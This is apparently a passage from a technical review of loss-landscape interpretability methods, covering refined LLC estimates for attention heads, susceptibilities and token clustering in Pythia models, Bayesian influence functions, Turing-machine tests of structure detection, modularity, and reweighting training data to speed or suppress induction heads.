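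For the whole network, the Hessian trace showed the boundaries at the ends of LM1 and LM3 but not the one between LM2 and LM3. The trace of the Fisher information matrix had a similar shape but was noisier. Estimates of the Hessian's rank were inconclusive, at about 8,300 by one method and 22,000 by another. At a minimum of the loss, the LLC is at least half this rank, so either figure would put the LLC in the thousands, but the sampled estimates were below 200. At least one of these methods must give estimates far from the true value.

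Ablating each head and tracking the damage through training did better, distinguishing the previous-token heads, the current-token head and one of the induction heads. It also showed more clearly than the refined LLC that head 0:0 spent much of its early training attending to spaces. The refined LLC was better at setting apart 1:6 and the current-token head. Ablation also usually takes less compute. Estimating the LLC once for every head at a single checkpoint takes 12,800 sampling steps, about a quarter as many steps as the whole training run.

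This comparison favours the refined LLC only modestly. It was also uneven, because the researchers ran the clustering algorithms on the LLC curves but judged the Hessian and ablation curves by eye. Clustering all three sets of curves in the same way would show whether the LLC separates the types of head better or merely produces smoother curves.

### Where human labels enter

The clustering needs no labels for the heads, but people still chose its inputs and interpreted its output. The components were attention heads, which the architecture defines, so a mechanism that occupies part of a head or is spread over several has no curve of its own. A later section covers attempts to find parts that the architecture does not provide. The researchers also included the curves for code, knowing that code is rich in induction patterns. The clustering produced groups without names, and to identify one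 group as induction heads, the researchers needed attention scores that Olsson and colleagues had designed for a mechanism they already understood.

Searches that start from a behaviour have the opposite strengths. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) searched Pythia models for heads that help resolve ambiguous words. In the 14-million-parameter model, one head gave the disambiguating word 76% of its attention on average, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. With such a search, we learn at once what a head may be for but, as with a probe, we find only what we thought to look for.

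*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares each head's weights with features derived from the text using a theory of early training. In Pythia-1.4B, heads in layer 13 specialised faster than those in layers 2 and 24. The method requires a prediction of what the weights should contain, but not a named behaviour.

### Two heads that divide a list of numbers

A smaller network makes it easier to see how heads divide their work. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer attention-only transformer with two heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To produce the next number in the sorted list, a head should attend to the smallest number larger than the current one and copy it. The weights show directly which numbers each head copies.

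In the first hundred steps or so, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads split the range into separate blocks, each handling some of them, and the LLC fell as the loss improved a little further. The LLC fell even without weight decay, as it had in the regression transformer. The paper concludes that dividing the numbers between the heads is a simpler solution than sharing them, although this is based on LLC estimates, not on a calculation of λ for the two arrangements.

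The training data determined whether the division lasted. In the original lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers favoured lists with closer numbers, with an average gap of 2.2, the heads again split the range, but one head's blocks kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. Eventually, one head copied every number and the other slightly suppressed this copying. Ablating the suppressing head did not affect accuracy and raised the loss only a little.

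The outcome also depended on the variance of the gaps. In lists with an average gap of about 5, a variance below 7 left one head almost switched off, a variance between about 7.6 and 10.5 led to suppression, and a higher variance led to a lasting division.

However, a fall in the LLC is not a reliable sign that heads are dividing their work, because it also fell slightly in a network with only one head. In a network with three heads, the third head switched from copying a small block of numbers to suppressing the other two heads. This change appeared in the loss on closely spaced lists but not in the LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals estimated the LLC only for the whole network, so they could not tell whether a curve for the third head alone would have shown the switch.

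## Language models probed by shifting their data

Researchers could tell the small language model's two induction heads apart by measuring them on code, but only because they thought to try it. Susceptibilities make such comparisons more systematic. They measure how strongly a component's geometry responds to a small shift in the data, which can be as small as making one token slightly more common in one context. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field.

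### From a data shift to a covariance

Suppose we replace a small fraction *h* of a model's usual text with code. The average loss at parameters *w* changes from *L*(*w*) to *L*(*w*) + *h*Δ*L*(*w*), where Δ*L* is the loss on code minus the loss on the usual text. The localized posterior changes too, because it gives more weight to parameters with a low loss on the new mixture.

For a component such as an attention head, let *φ* be the increase in the usual loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. The average of *φ* over the localized posterior, multiplied by *nβ*, is the estimate of the component's refined LLC. The susceptibility is 1/(*nβ*) times the rate at which this average changes with *h*.

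We could estimate that rate by sampling twice, with and without the extra code, but there is a shortcut. The shift multiplies the weight of each parameter setting by a factor proportional to exp(−*nβh*Δ*L*), which for small *h* is close to 1 − *nβh*Δ*L*. Settings where Δ*L* is above average therefore lose weight. If *φ* also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Working this out gives

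χ = −Cov(*φ*, Δ*L*)

where the covariance says how far the two quantities rise and fall together over the original localized posterior. Researchers therefore don't have to retrain the model, or run new chains for each shift. They run SGLD chains on the usual data and record both losses along the way.

The susceptibility is closely related to the change in a head's refined LLC between two datasets, but differs from it because *φ* always measures the loss on the usual text.

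The smallest possible shift makes one token *y* more common after one context *x*. If ℓ is the loss on that token, its susceptibility is

χ(*xy*) = −Cov(*φ*, ℓ − *L*)

Over the usual text, these per-token values average to zero. Over a different dataset, they average to the susceptibility for that dataset.

### What the sign means

A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token by more than average. Baker and colleagues say such a head "expresses" the token, meaning the head helps predict the token. They call a positive value "suppression".

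The following made-up numbers describe two heads and three equally common types of token. Each covariance is between a head's *φ* and the loss on one type of token.

| Token type | Covariance, head A | Susceptibility, head A | Covariance, head B | Susceptibility, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Word ending | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Closing bracket | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

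The covariances average 0.3 for both heads, and each susceptibility is 0.3 minus the covariance. Head A looks like an induction head, since damage to it mostly affects repeated phrases. Head B matters most for closing brackets and hinders the prediction of repeated phrases.

The word "suppression" does not describe head A's effect on closing brackets well. Damaging the head makes closing brackets slightly harder to predict, so the head helps, but its susceptibility is positive because it helps less than average. Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with a more direct measure, the effect of a head's output weights on each token's score, and found no clear relation between the two.

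### The induction circuit in a table of responses

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer, 16-head language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, court opinions, emails and scientific abstracts. For each layer, they built a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in it.

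The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and every head contributed to it about equally. Word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets were on one side of this component, and word starts and spaces were on the other. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide the stream of tokens into words.

Some of this agreement between heads may come from the estimator. The covariance requires the average of ℓ − *L*, which the estimator computes from chains that move all the model's weights, not just the head's. Every head's calculation therefore uses the same average, which makes the columns more alike.

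The second component explained much less variance, 1.8% in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the heads by function. Five heads had positive loadings: the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads. All the others had negative loadings. The component also contrasted tokens in repeated patterns with word endings. The signs imply that the five heads help to predict repeated patterns while the rest of the network hinders those predictions. Three more models with different random seeds gave the same result, although the heads with these functions differed between models.

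The match is impressive because the analysis used no attention scores. However, standard descriptions of the induction circuit don't include a current-token head, so the researchers had to widen the definition to include one. They also analysed the layers separately, which cannot show that heads in different layers belong together. When a later analysis put all 16 heads into one matrix, the second component mostly contrasted the two layers, although the five heads still had the highest loadings within their own layers.

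The third component, which picked out closing brackets, had a looser connection to a known mechanism. Ablations had already linked three of its five positively loaded heads to matching brackets.

Susceptibilities also distinguish uses of the same token. For one first-layer head, "to" had positive susceptibilities as an ordinary English word and negative ones as part of a LaTeX command in scientific papers. For the heads and datasets Baker and colleagues compared, however, a token's susceptibility barely correlated with the change in the token's loss when the head was ablated. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means ablation, the usual causal test, does not confirm individual susceptibility values.

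### How the map of tokens develops

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same network through training. They computed 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for each of 260,000 tokens, then used UMAP to draw maps on which tokens with similar susceptibilities lie close together. UMAP is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours but can distort larger distances. They then coloured the tokens by eight categories, such as numbers, word endings, spaces and induction patterns.

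At step 900, the end of stage LM1, the map was a long, thin body with the colours mixed together. By step 17,500, the end of LM4, the body had thickened and the colours had separated into bands, with induction patterns along one side and word endings along the other. The finished map reminded the researchers of a "rainbow serpent", and they compared its growth to that of an embryo.

The thickening coincides with the formation of the induction heads. It does not depend on UMAP, since the second principal component's share of the variance among induction patterns also rose, from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The maps don't show exactly when the change happened, because the researchers drew them at only four checkpoints, chosen using the known LLC stages. The average susceptibility of induction patterns gives a finer timeline. It began to rise slowly at about step 2,000 and rapidly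 some time before step 10,000. But computing this average requires defining an induction pattern, so it is not a label-free signal.

The more interesting result is a group of spacing tokens that nobody had been looking for. The group had split off from the main body by step 9,000, and by the end of training it had rejoined the body as a "spacing fin". Its tokens are spaces or line breaks that follow other spacing tokens. Those nearer the edge of the fin follow more of them, in some cases hundreds.

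Wang and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to count spaces. In support, they found that the heads' average susceptibilities vary with the number of preceding spaces, a comparison that doesn't use the map. They don't explain how the counting would work, and they didn't test the idea with ablations. The need to count may also come from the tokenizer, which often encodes a run of spaces as many separate tokens.

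The fin depends on the mapping method more than the thickening does. Wang and colleagues varied UMAP's main setting, the number of neighbours, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting. But the fin is invisible in a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance, because its tokens sit in the middle of a dense cluster. The fin may therefore reflect real differences that account for little of the total variation and that UMAP enlarges. All four training runs ended with a fin, but its tokens split off from the body in only two, so the detachment isn't a reliable developmental event.

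### Clusters in the Pythia models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, took UMAP out of the analysis and used it only for illustrations. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens across 32 components of Pythia-14M and searched for clusters directly in the 32-dimensional data.

The clustering algorithm connects each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. It then starts from a random token and searches around it for a group with low conductance, which is roughly the share of the group's links that lead outside it. Conductance is near 1 for a random group and near 0 for an isolated one. The algorithm removes each group it finds and repeats the search. It discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens, as well as the dense central mass where it can find no boundary.

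This produced 510 clusters, averaging 976 tokens each. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from those that mark italics. Opening and closing quotation marks are also in separate clusters. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would". Several chains of clusters follow the order of a document's syntax, for example from the opening bracket of an HTML tag to the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag.

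Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using modes, which are patterns in how tokens follow contexts. Modes come from a singular value decomposition of the table of probabilities for every context and next token. For example, in a language where a full stop can precede either a capitalised word or a new line, one mode represents the two continuations together and another represents the contrast between them. A context in which both are equally likely does not contribute to the contrast mode.

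A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the data. Two tokens should therefore have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned. Because nobody can compute the modes of real text, the theory explains why clusters might form but can't predict which ones will.

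The researchers repeated the search in five larger models:

| Parameters | Clusters | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the falling numbers probably reflect a limit of the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances become noisier with more components. The groups found in Pythia-14M stayed together in the larger models, with conductances well below 1. This is a modest test, since tokens that look alike should stay close in any model that has learned basic syntax.

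Computing the susceptibilities took up to five days on 16 to 40 high-end GPUs, depending on the model. Baker and colleagues estimated that a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, so it is expensive to follow a large model through training.

### Do the clusters come from the model?

To test whether the loss landscape matters, Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis after disturbing the weights with Gaussian noise, which ignores the loss. They found 288 clusters, which were smaller, averaging 567 tokens, and each contained a narrower mix of tokens. With this noise, the analysis also did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. So the localized posterior adds detail, but the analysis finds more than half as many clusters without it.

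The sampler settings may have reduced the difference. With *γ* = 300 and *nβ* = 3, curvature well below 100 hardly affects the sampling, so in directions with such low curvature the localized posterior is itself close to Gaussian noise.

As another check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders. They used autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active at the relevant token in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. One cluster consists of "True" and "False" as answers to mathematics problems. Its matching feature was active in 90% of those contexts and 0.2% of contexts from other clusters.

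The comparison shows that two quite different methods can find the same patterns, but not that either method was needed to find them. Some clusters contain a single token in similar contexts, and a feature that responds to that token would match such a cluster however the researchers had formed it. A useful control would be to measure the match rate for groups built from the text alone, such as all occurrences of a token after a given word.

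After the algorithm had clustered the tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each cluster with a description, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. They judged that a single theme covered more than 90% of the tokens for most of the clusters in a random sample of 30. The labels can't have influenced which tokens the algorithm grouped together, but they do affect how meaningful the groups seem. People recognise "closing HTML tag" at once, whereas a real but unfamiliar pattern might look like noise.

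### The same covariance between two examples

A susceptibility relates a component to a token. If we replace the component's loss with the loss on another example, the same formula measures how two examples depend on shared parameters.

Statisticians have long used influence functions to ask how the loss on one example would change if training gave slightly more weight to another. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist in a degenerate landscape. In practice, people add a small constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by defining the influence between examples *i* and *j* as

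BIF(*i*, *j*) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where the covariance is again over the localized posterior. A negative value means that giving more weight to *i* should lower the loss on *j*. In a regular model with plenty of data, the formula agrees with the classical one.

In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest relationships between tokens included translations, such as "She" and "elle", and different ways of writing a number, such as "3" and "three". For an image classifier, the method often selected the same influential training images as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. It also predicted the results of retraining on altered datasets about as well as the best existing methods. Its main advantage is that one set of chains gives the influence between every pair of tokens. Kreer and colleagues caution that *β* and *γ* are part of the definition, and that there is no theory for choosing them.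 Later sections cover retraining on reweighted data and using such measurements to detect anomalies.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) drop the minus sign and apply the covariance to any two inputs, whether or not the model trained on them. If two tasks use separate weights, disturbing the weights for one should not affect the other, so the covariance between the tasks should be zero. They tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and a map based on the kernel separated the two tasks. Division problems with the answer zero formed a small group of their own.

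This agrees with the prediction, but the researchers gave the tasks separate vocabularies to encourage separate mechanisms and did not verify that the network formed them. The test therefore does not show how reliably low covariance indicates separate mechanisms in other networks.

For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a map of 10,000 images resembled WordNet, a human-compiled hierarchy of concepts. Adam and colleagues also drew the map at several checkpoints. It had no clear structure before training, then separated animals from objects, and later formed finer groups such as dogs. They used WordNet to check the result but not to compute the kernel.

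### Influence that changes sign during training

If networks learn in stages, the same example may help at one time and harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive this from a posterior divided between two solutions. Let *p* be the probability of one of them. The division adds the following to the covariance between the losses on *i* and *j*:

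*p*(1 − *p*) × (change in ℓᵢ between the solutions) × (change in ℓⱼ)

For example, if switching solutions lowers one loss by 2 and the other by 1, the added covariance is 0.5 when the solutions are equally likely but 0.18 when *p* is 0.9. Influence should therefore peak at the transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. If that change lowers one loss and raises the other, the added term is negative and can reverse the sign of the influence.

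Lee and colleagues tested this on a small deep linear network that learns the properties of plants and animals. It first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on a dog example initially helped the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the two groups separated.

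Retraining without the dog example confirmed these changes, as the effects on the other losses followed a similar course. Removing an example for a short period did the most damage when its measured influence peaked. A classical influence function with the usual added constant followed the same trend, so this experiment does not show that the Bayesian version is needed.

The derivation also may not explain how the peaks arise. It assumes a posterior that covers both solutions, but a chain that starts at one checkpoint may stay near a single solution and miss the added term.

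Lee and colleagues averaged the influence between classes of tokens in Pythia. Influence among induction patterns began to strengthen at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. An earlier study of Pythia had reported a similar course for the induction circuit. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

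The theory suggests that peaks in influence could reveal unknown transitions. These language-model experiments are a weaker test of this, because the researchers defined the token classes in advance and compared the induction curve with a known development. A search for new transitions would have to find peaks in the full matrix of influences between individual tokens, without first averaging it by class.

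## Tests of whether geometry finds a program's parts

Researchers can use the refined LLC and susceptibilities to distinguish attention heads, but the architecture already divides the network into heads. A harder test is whether the loss landscape can reveal functional parts that nobody marked in advance. To check the answer, researchers need a system whose parts they already know. They don't know the parts of a trained language model, so some have turned to Turing machines.

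### Making a program noisy

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a few internal states. For each combination of symbol and state, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move the head. The table is the program, and for small machines a person can work out what each rule does.

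Such programs are discrete. The next state is either "accept" or "reject", with nothing in between, so the loss has no slope or curvature to measure. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) gets around this by adding reading errors. It runs the program on a universal Turing machine, which simulates other machines by looking up their rules on a tape. The machine may misread an entry each time it looks one up. The probabilities of the different misreadings are the parameters, and the ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

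For a given input and a fixed number of steps, the probability of a wrong answer is a polynomial in these parameters. The loss is the square of that probability, averaged over the inputs. This loss is zero at a correct program and smooth nearby, and it has the same λ as the usual loss based on log probabilities.

The hypothesis is that the loss near a solution encodes how the solution works internally, not only which answers it gives. If so, a Bayesian posterior could assign a higher probability to one algorithm than to another that gives the same answers. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. A program's internal structure has no general definition, so researchers have to test the hypothesis on one kind of structure at a time.

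One of Murfet and Troiani's examples is a program that sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate rules. Misreading a rule for the first group can't spoil an input from the second. The Hessian entry for two misreadings *i* and *j* is

2 × average over inputs of *g*ᵢ(*x*) *g*ⱼ(*x*)

where *g*ᵢ(*x*) counts the ways in which a single misreading of type *i* changes the answer on input *x*. If *i* belongs to one group's rules and *j* to the other's, one of the two counts is always zero. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros between the two sets of rules.

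They also work through a complete example, a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It starts in the state "reject" and moves right past every B. At the first A, it switches to "accept" and stays there. There are 30 ways to misread an entry in its table. For the six strings of one or two letters and a run of two steps, only six of these misreadings can change an answer on their own:

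| Symbol | State | Misreading | Strings it can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | switches to "accept" | B |
| A | reject | stays in "reject" | BA |
| A | accept | switches to "reject" | A, AB, AA |
| B | reject | switches to "accept" | B, BA, BB |
| B | reject | head stays in place | BA |
| B | reject | head moves left | BA |

On the string A, failing to accept at the first reading of the A doesn't change the result, because the head stays there and reads the A again. On BA, the machine reaches the A only at its second step and has no time left to correct the error.

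Three of the misreadings spoil only BA, so two combinations of them leave the loss flat to second order. Together with the 24 harmless misreadings, this makes 26 flat directions and 4 curved ones. However, moving along either of the two combinations would require a negative probability, so no actual noisy machine can do it.

Programs that recover from errors have flatter losses. If changing an answer takes at least *C* + 1 misreadings, the loss rises no faster than the power 2(*C* + 1) of the parameters. Murfet and Troiani proved that λ is at most *d*/(2(*C* + 1)) for *d* misreadings of this kind, with the other entries held exact. For the 24 harmless misreadings, *C* = 1, so λ is at most 6. If the program could not recover from any of them, the bound would be 12.

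### Thousands of machines for one task

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on many more programs. It used susceptibilities, which measure how a component's geometry responds to a small shift in the data. Here each component is one rule, and each shift makes one input string more common.

The task was to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0. The machines only read the tape and always move right. They have a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two intermediate states. With 15 rules to choose, there are about 30.5 billion possible machines, of which 18,980,499 gave the right answer on all 28 strings of up to three symbols. Many of these differed only in rules they never used on those strings. Counting such machines as one left 38,019, and the researchers estimated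 28 × 15 = 420 susceptibilities for each.

The first structure they looked for was path separation. In a path-separable machine, accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same state after the start. Suppose that accepted strings never visit the intermediate state *s*₂. If one of its rules is noisy and all other rules are exact, the loss on an accepted string stays at zero. This removes one term from the covariance that defines the susceptibility, and what remains has the form

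*p* × (average loss on the string) + *q*

where *p* and *q* depend on the rule but not on the string. The susceptibilities of accepted strings to the rules of *s*₂ are therefore mixtures of at most two patterns, which means that this block of the matrix has a rank of at most 2. The same holds for rejected strings and the states that only accepted strings visit.

Every path-separable machine passed this test, as it had to, because the bound holds exactly even for estimates from a few samples. More informatively, the converse also held. Every machine that was not path-separable exceeded the bound, however the researchers divided the two intermediate states between the accepting and rejecting sides. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because the third pattern in the blocks that exceeded the bound was typically about half as strong as the first. There were no exceptions among the 38,019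 machines, but nobody has proved the converse for other machines.

A single block was less reliable. With one intermediate state on each side, the block for rejected strings had rank 2 in most machines, whether or not the paths were separate. With both intermediate states on the accepting side, 8,666 machines violated the division, and the only available block missed two of them.

The second structure was symmetry. The task treats A like 0 and B like 1, and some machines do the same. Snikkers and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a symmetry in the program produces a matching symmetry in its susceptibilities. They tested this by measuring the share of each matrix's squared size that violated the symmetry. The median share was 1.5% for machines that handled the two alphabets identically and 18% for the others.

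These tests start from a named structure, so they are not label-free. Principal component analysis of all the matrices came closer. Its first component had a correlation of −0.97 with how often strings strayed to the wrong side and 0.84 with how long the machine took to decide, although the analysis had no information about either property. But it compared thousands of solutions to one task, whereas someone studying a language model usually has one network, or a few. The rank test works on a single machine, but only for someone who already suspects path separation, and the number of divisions to check doubles with each extra intermediate state.

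The researchers also drew maps of the machines and found clusters that matched combinations of rules, such as whether a machine stays in its start state when it reads a B. They found these combinations by trial and error after seeing the clusters. Some of the finer groups appeared only when they raised the inverse temperature from 30 to 1,000, so the visible structure depends on how closely the sampler keeps to regions of low loss.

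Like attention heads, the rules were components known in advance. The geometry showed how they fit together, including which states were used for accepted strings and which for rejected ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that susceptibilities can group known components correctly, but it doesn't show that they can find those components.

Part of the grouping may not require susceptibilities. In a path-separable machine, misreading a single accepting-side rule cannot change the result for a rejected string, nor can misreading a single rejecting-side rule change the result for an accepted one, so the Hessian has a block of zeros here too. However, Snikkers and colleagues give a minimal example in which susceptibilities detect an error that the Hessian misses.

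### Modules and additive losses

A neural network may have modules, groups of parameters that interact little with the rest. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes using degeneracy to look for them. It replaces the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with altered weights and those of the original. The original weights always minimise this loss, even if training is unfinished. A loss of zero also means that the outputs are unchanged on every example, which an unchanged average training loss does not guarantee.

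If two modules share no inputs, outputs or weights, the behavioural loss is the sum of a loss for each. For example, suppose one module outputs *abx*₁ and the other *cdx*₂, where the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the trained weights are *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, the behavioural loss is

(*ab* − 6)² + (*cd* − 6)²

No term in the loss contains weights from both modules, so the Hessian entries between them are zero. We can offset a change in *a* with a change in *b* without affecting how *c* and *d* offset each other. Each module has λ = 1/2, and the whole network has λ = 1.

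The modules can be connected by adding *ax*₁, a value from inside the first module, to the output of the second. The loss then gains the term (*a* − 2)², because changing *a* changes the second output even if *ab* stays at 6. This fixes *a* at 2 and *b* at 3, so the first module loses its free direction and λ rises to 3/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue from cases like this that modular networks should, all else being equal, have a lower LLC. If training favours degenerate solutions, it should therefore favour modular ones. But their calculation holds the connections between modules fixed, and changing those connections could create other free directions. There may also be many more non-modular solutions than modular ones. They present the argument only as a heuristic.

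The argument also suggests a way to measure how separate two modules are. At a loss tolerance of ε, a connection with a weight below √ε has almost no effect on the low-loss volume and counts as absent. For a stronger connection of weight *w*, the number of free directions it removes is roughly proportional to

log(*w*/√ε)

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives two connections of weight 0.01 the same total score as one of weight 0.1. To find modules, one would divide the network into groups so that the total score of the connections between them is as small as possible. The formula assumes that the connections constrain the network independently, which Bushnaq and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. There is also no settled way to choose ε.

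Their analysis gives a reason to doubt that attention heads are always the right units. If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on all the data, part of what one head contributes can move to the other without changing the network's output, so the loss doesn't determine how the computation is divided between them. Neurons have the same problem if they switch on and off for exactly the same inputs.

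Two parts of a network may also look separate only on some inputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues look for directions in parameter space that can be removed on some inputs without changing the output (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, finds the directions and the relevant inputs together, whereas the data-refined LLC requires a researcher to choose the dataset. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also looks for circuits that are active on only a few inputs.

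### Coordinates, data and alternative structures

Even a loss that splits into separate terms doesn't settle what the parts are. The loss *u*² + *v*² is a sum of one term for *u* and one for *v*, but it also equals

(*u* + *v*)²/2 + (*u* − *v*)²/2

which suggests that the parts are *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. The exact λ is the same in either description, but the list of parts is not, so a method for finding parts needs some further reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

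For Turing machines, the geometry depends on the universal machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of computing it. Errors in that part then have no effect, so the loss no longer reflects its structure. Murfet and Troiani don't think any universal machine is uniquely correct. Snikkers and colleagues got very similar results with two universal machines, even though one violates a condition of the symmetry theorem. But both machines simulate the program step by step, so this is a limited test of how much the choice matters.

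The measured geometry also depends on the data, because rules that the inputs never use don't affect the loss. This is why nearly 19 million machines could count as 38,019 distinct ones. Machines that count as the same here can give different answers on longer strings, or on strings that mix the two alphabets, such as 0B1A. Parts that matter only on such inputs don't affect the measured geometry, however accurate the sampling.

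Different structures can also compute the same function. The 38,019 machines agree on every test string but compute the answers differently, and their susceptibilities reflect some of those differences. Less detailed measurements can miss them. Murfet and Troiani compare two programs for detecting an A, one written naturally and one found by random sampling in an earlier study. The curvature is the same for the entry they examine in both programs, although the programs write different symbols and move the head differently. Matching geometry in a few directions is therefore weak evidence that two networks work the same way, and a structure found in one network may not exist in another that gives the same answers.

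## Changing the training data to speed up or prevent a structure

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, and an intervention is a stronger test. If a geometric measurement tracks a real structure, training data chosen to change the measurement should also change the structure. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this on a small language model and on networks that classify strings of parentheses. They use "patterning" to mean working backwards from a desired internal change to the data that should produce it.

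### From a response matrix to new data

The method starts from susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues describe as a kind of rate of change of the LLC when the data shift. Suppose two attention heads respond as follows when one percentage point of the usual text is replaced with code or with fiction (the numbers are made up):

| | One point more code | One point more fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3 | +1 |
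| Head B | +1 | +2 |

We want to raise the measurement for head A by 5 and leave head B unchanged. If *c* and *f* are the changes in code and fiction, we need

3*c* + *f* = 5 and *c* + 2*f* = 0

The solution is *c* = 2 and *f* = −1, so we add two points of code and remove one point of fiction.

In practice, a response matrix has a few rows and thousands of columns, with one column for each token or training example, so many changes to the data would reach the same target. The pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no change reaches the target exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible. Researchers then set each example's weight to 1 plus its change and retrain the network with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

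The answer is unreliable if the rows are too similar. Suppose head B's responses were 3 and 1.1. The same target would then require about 18 points more code and 50 points less fiction. If a measurement error turned the 1.1 into 1.2, the answer would drop to 10 points more code and 25 points less fiction. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, therefore recommend a modified inverse that damps the weakest patterns in the matrix. They also note that the calculation holds only for small changes. In practice, researchers use it to choose the direction of the change and find the size by trial.

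### Hastening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet started with the two-layer language model in which the second principal component of the susceptibilities had separated the induction circuit from the other heads. The pseudo-inverse gives a simple rule for strengthening or weakening a single component, which is to reweight each token according to its score on that component.

Tokens in repeated phrases have strongly negative scores. The researchers gave tokens with scores below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition, and tokens with scores above 0 a weight of 1. Between these scores the weight changed linearly, so a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5 in the strongest condition. The condition with all weights at 1 was the control. The researchers trained four networks in each condition for about 20,000 steps, repeating 4,000 steps' worth of data several times.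 In the original run, the induction heads had formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in the control and ended with higher scores for matching repeated patterns. The control networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while networks trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Wang and Murfet plot the timing but do not state how many steps earlier the heads formed. The runs with a weight of 0 continued well past the point when the circuit normally forms, so this was more than a slight delay, although the heads might still have formed in a longer run.

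The geometry changed when the induction circuit was suppressed, but strengthening the circuit did not produce the opposite change. In one network per condition, the second component's share of the variance was 3.0% in the control and 1.0% with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, where more induction heads formed, it was 2.9% and 2.2%. Suppressing the circuit also somewhat changed the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and gave the highest loss on ordinary text of the four conditions.

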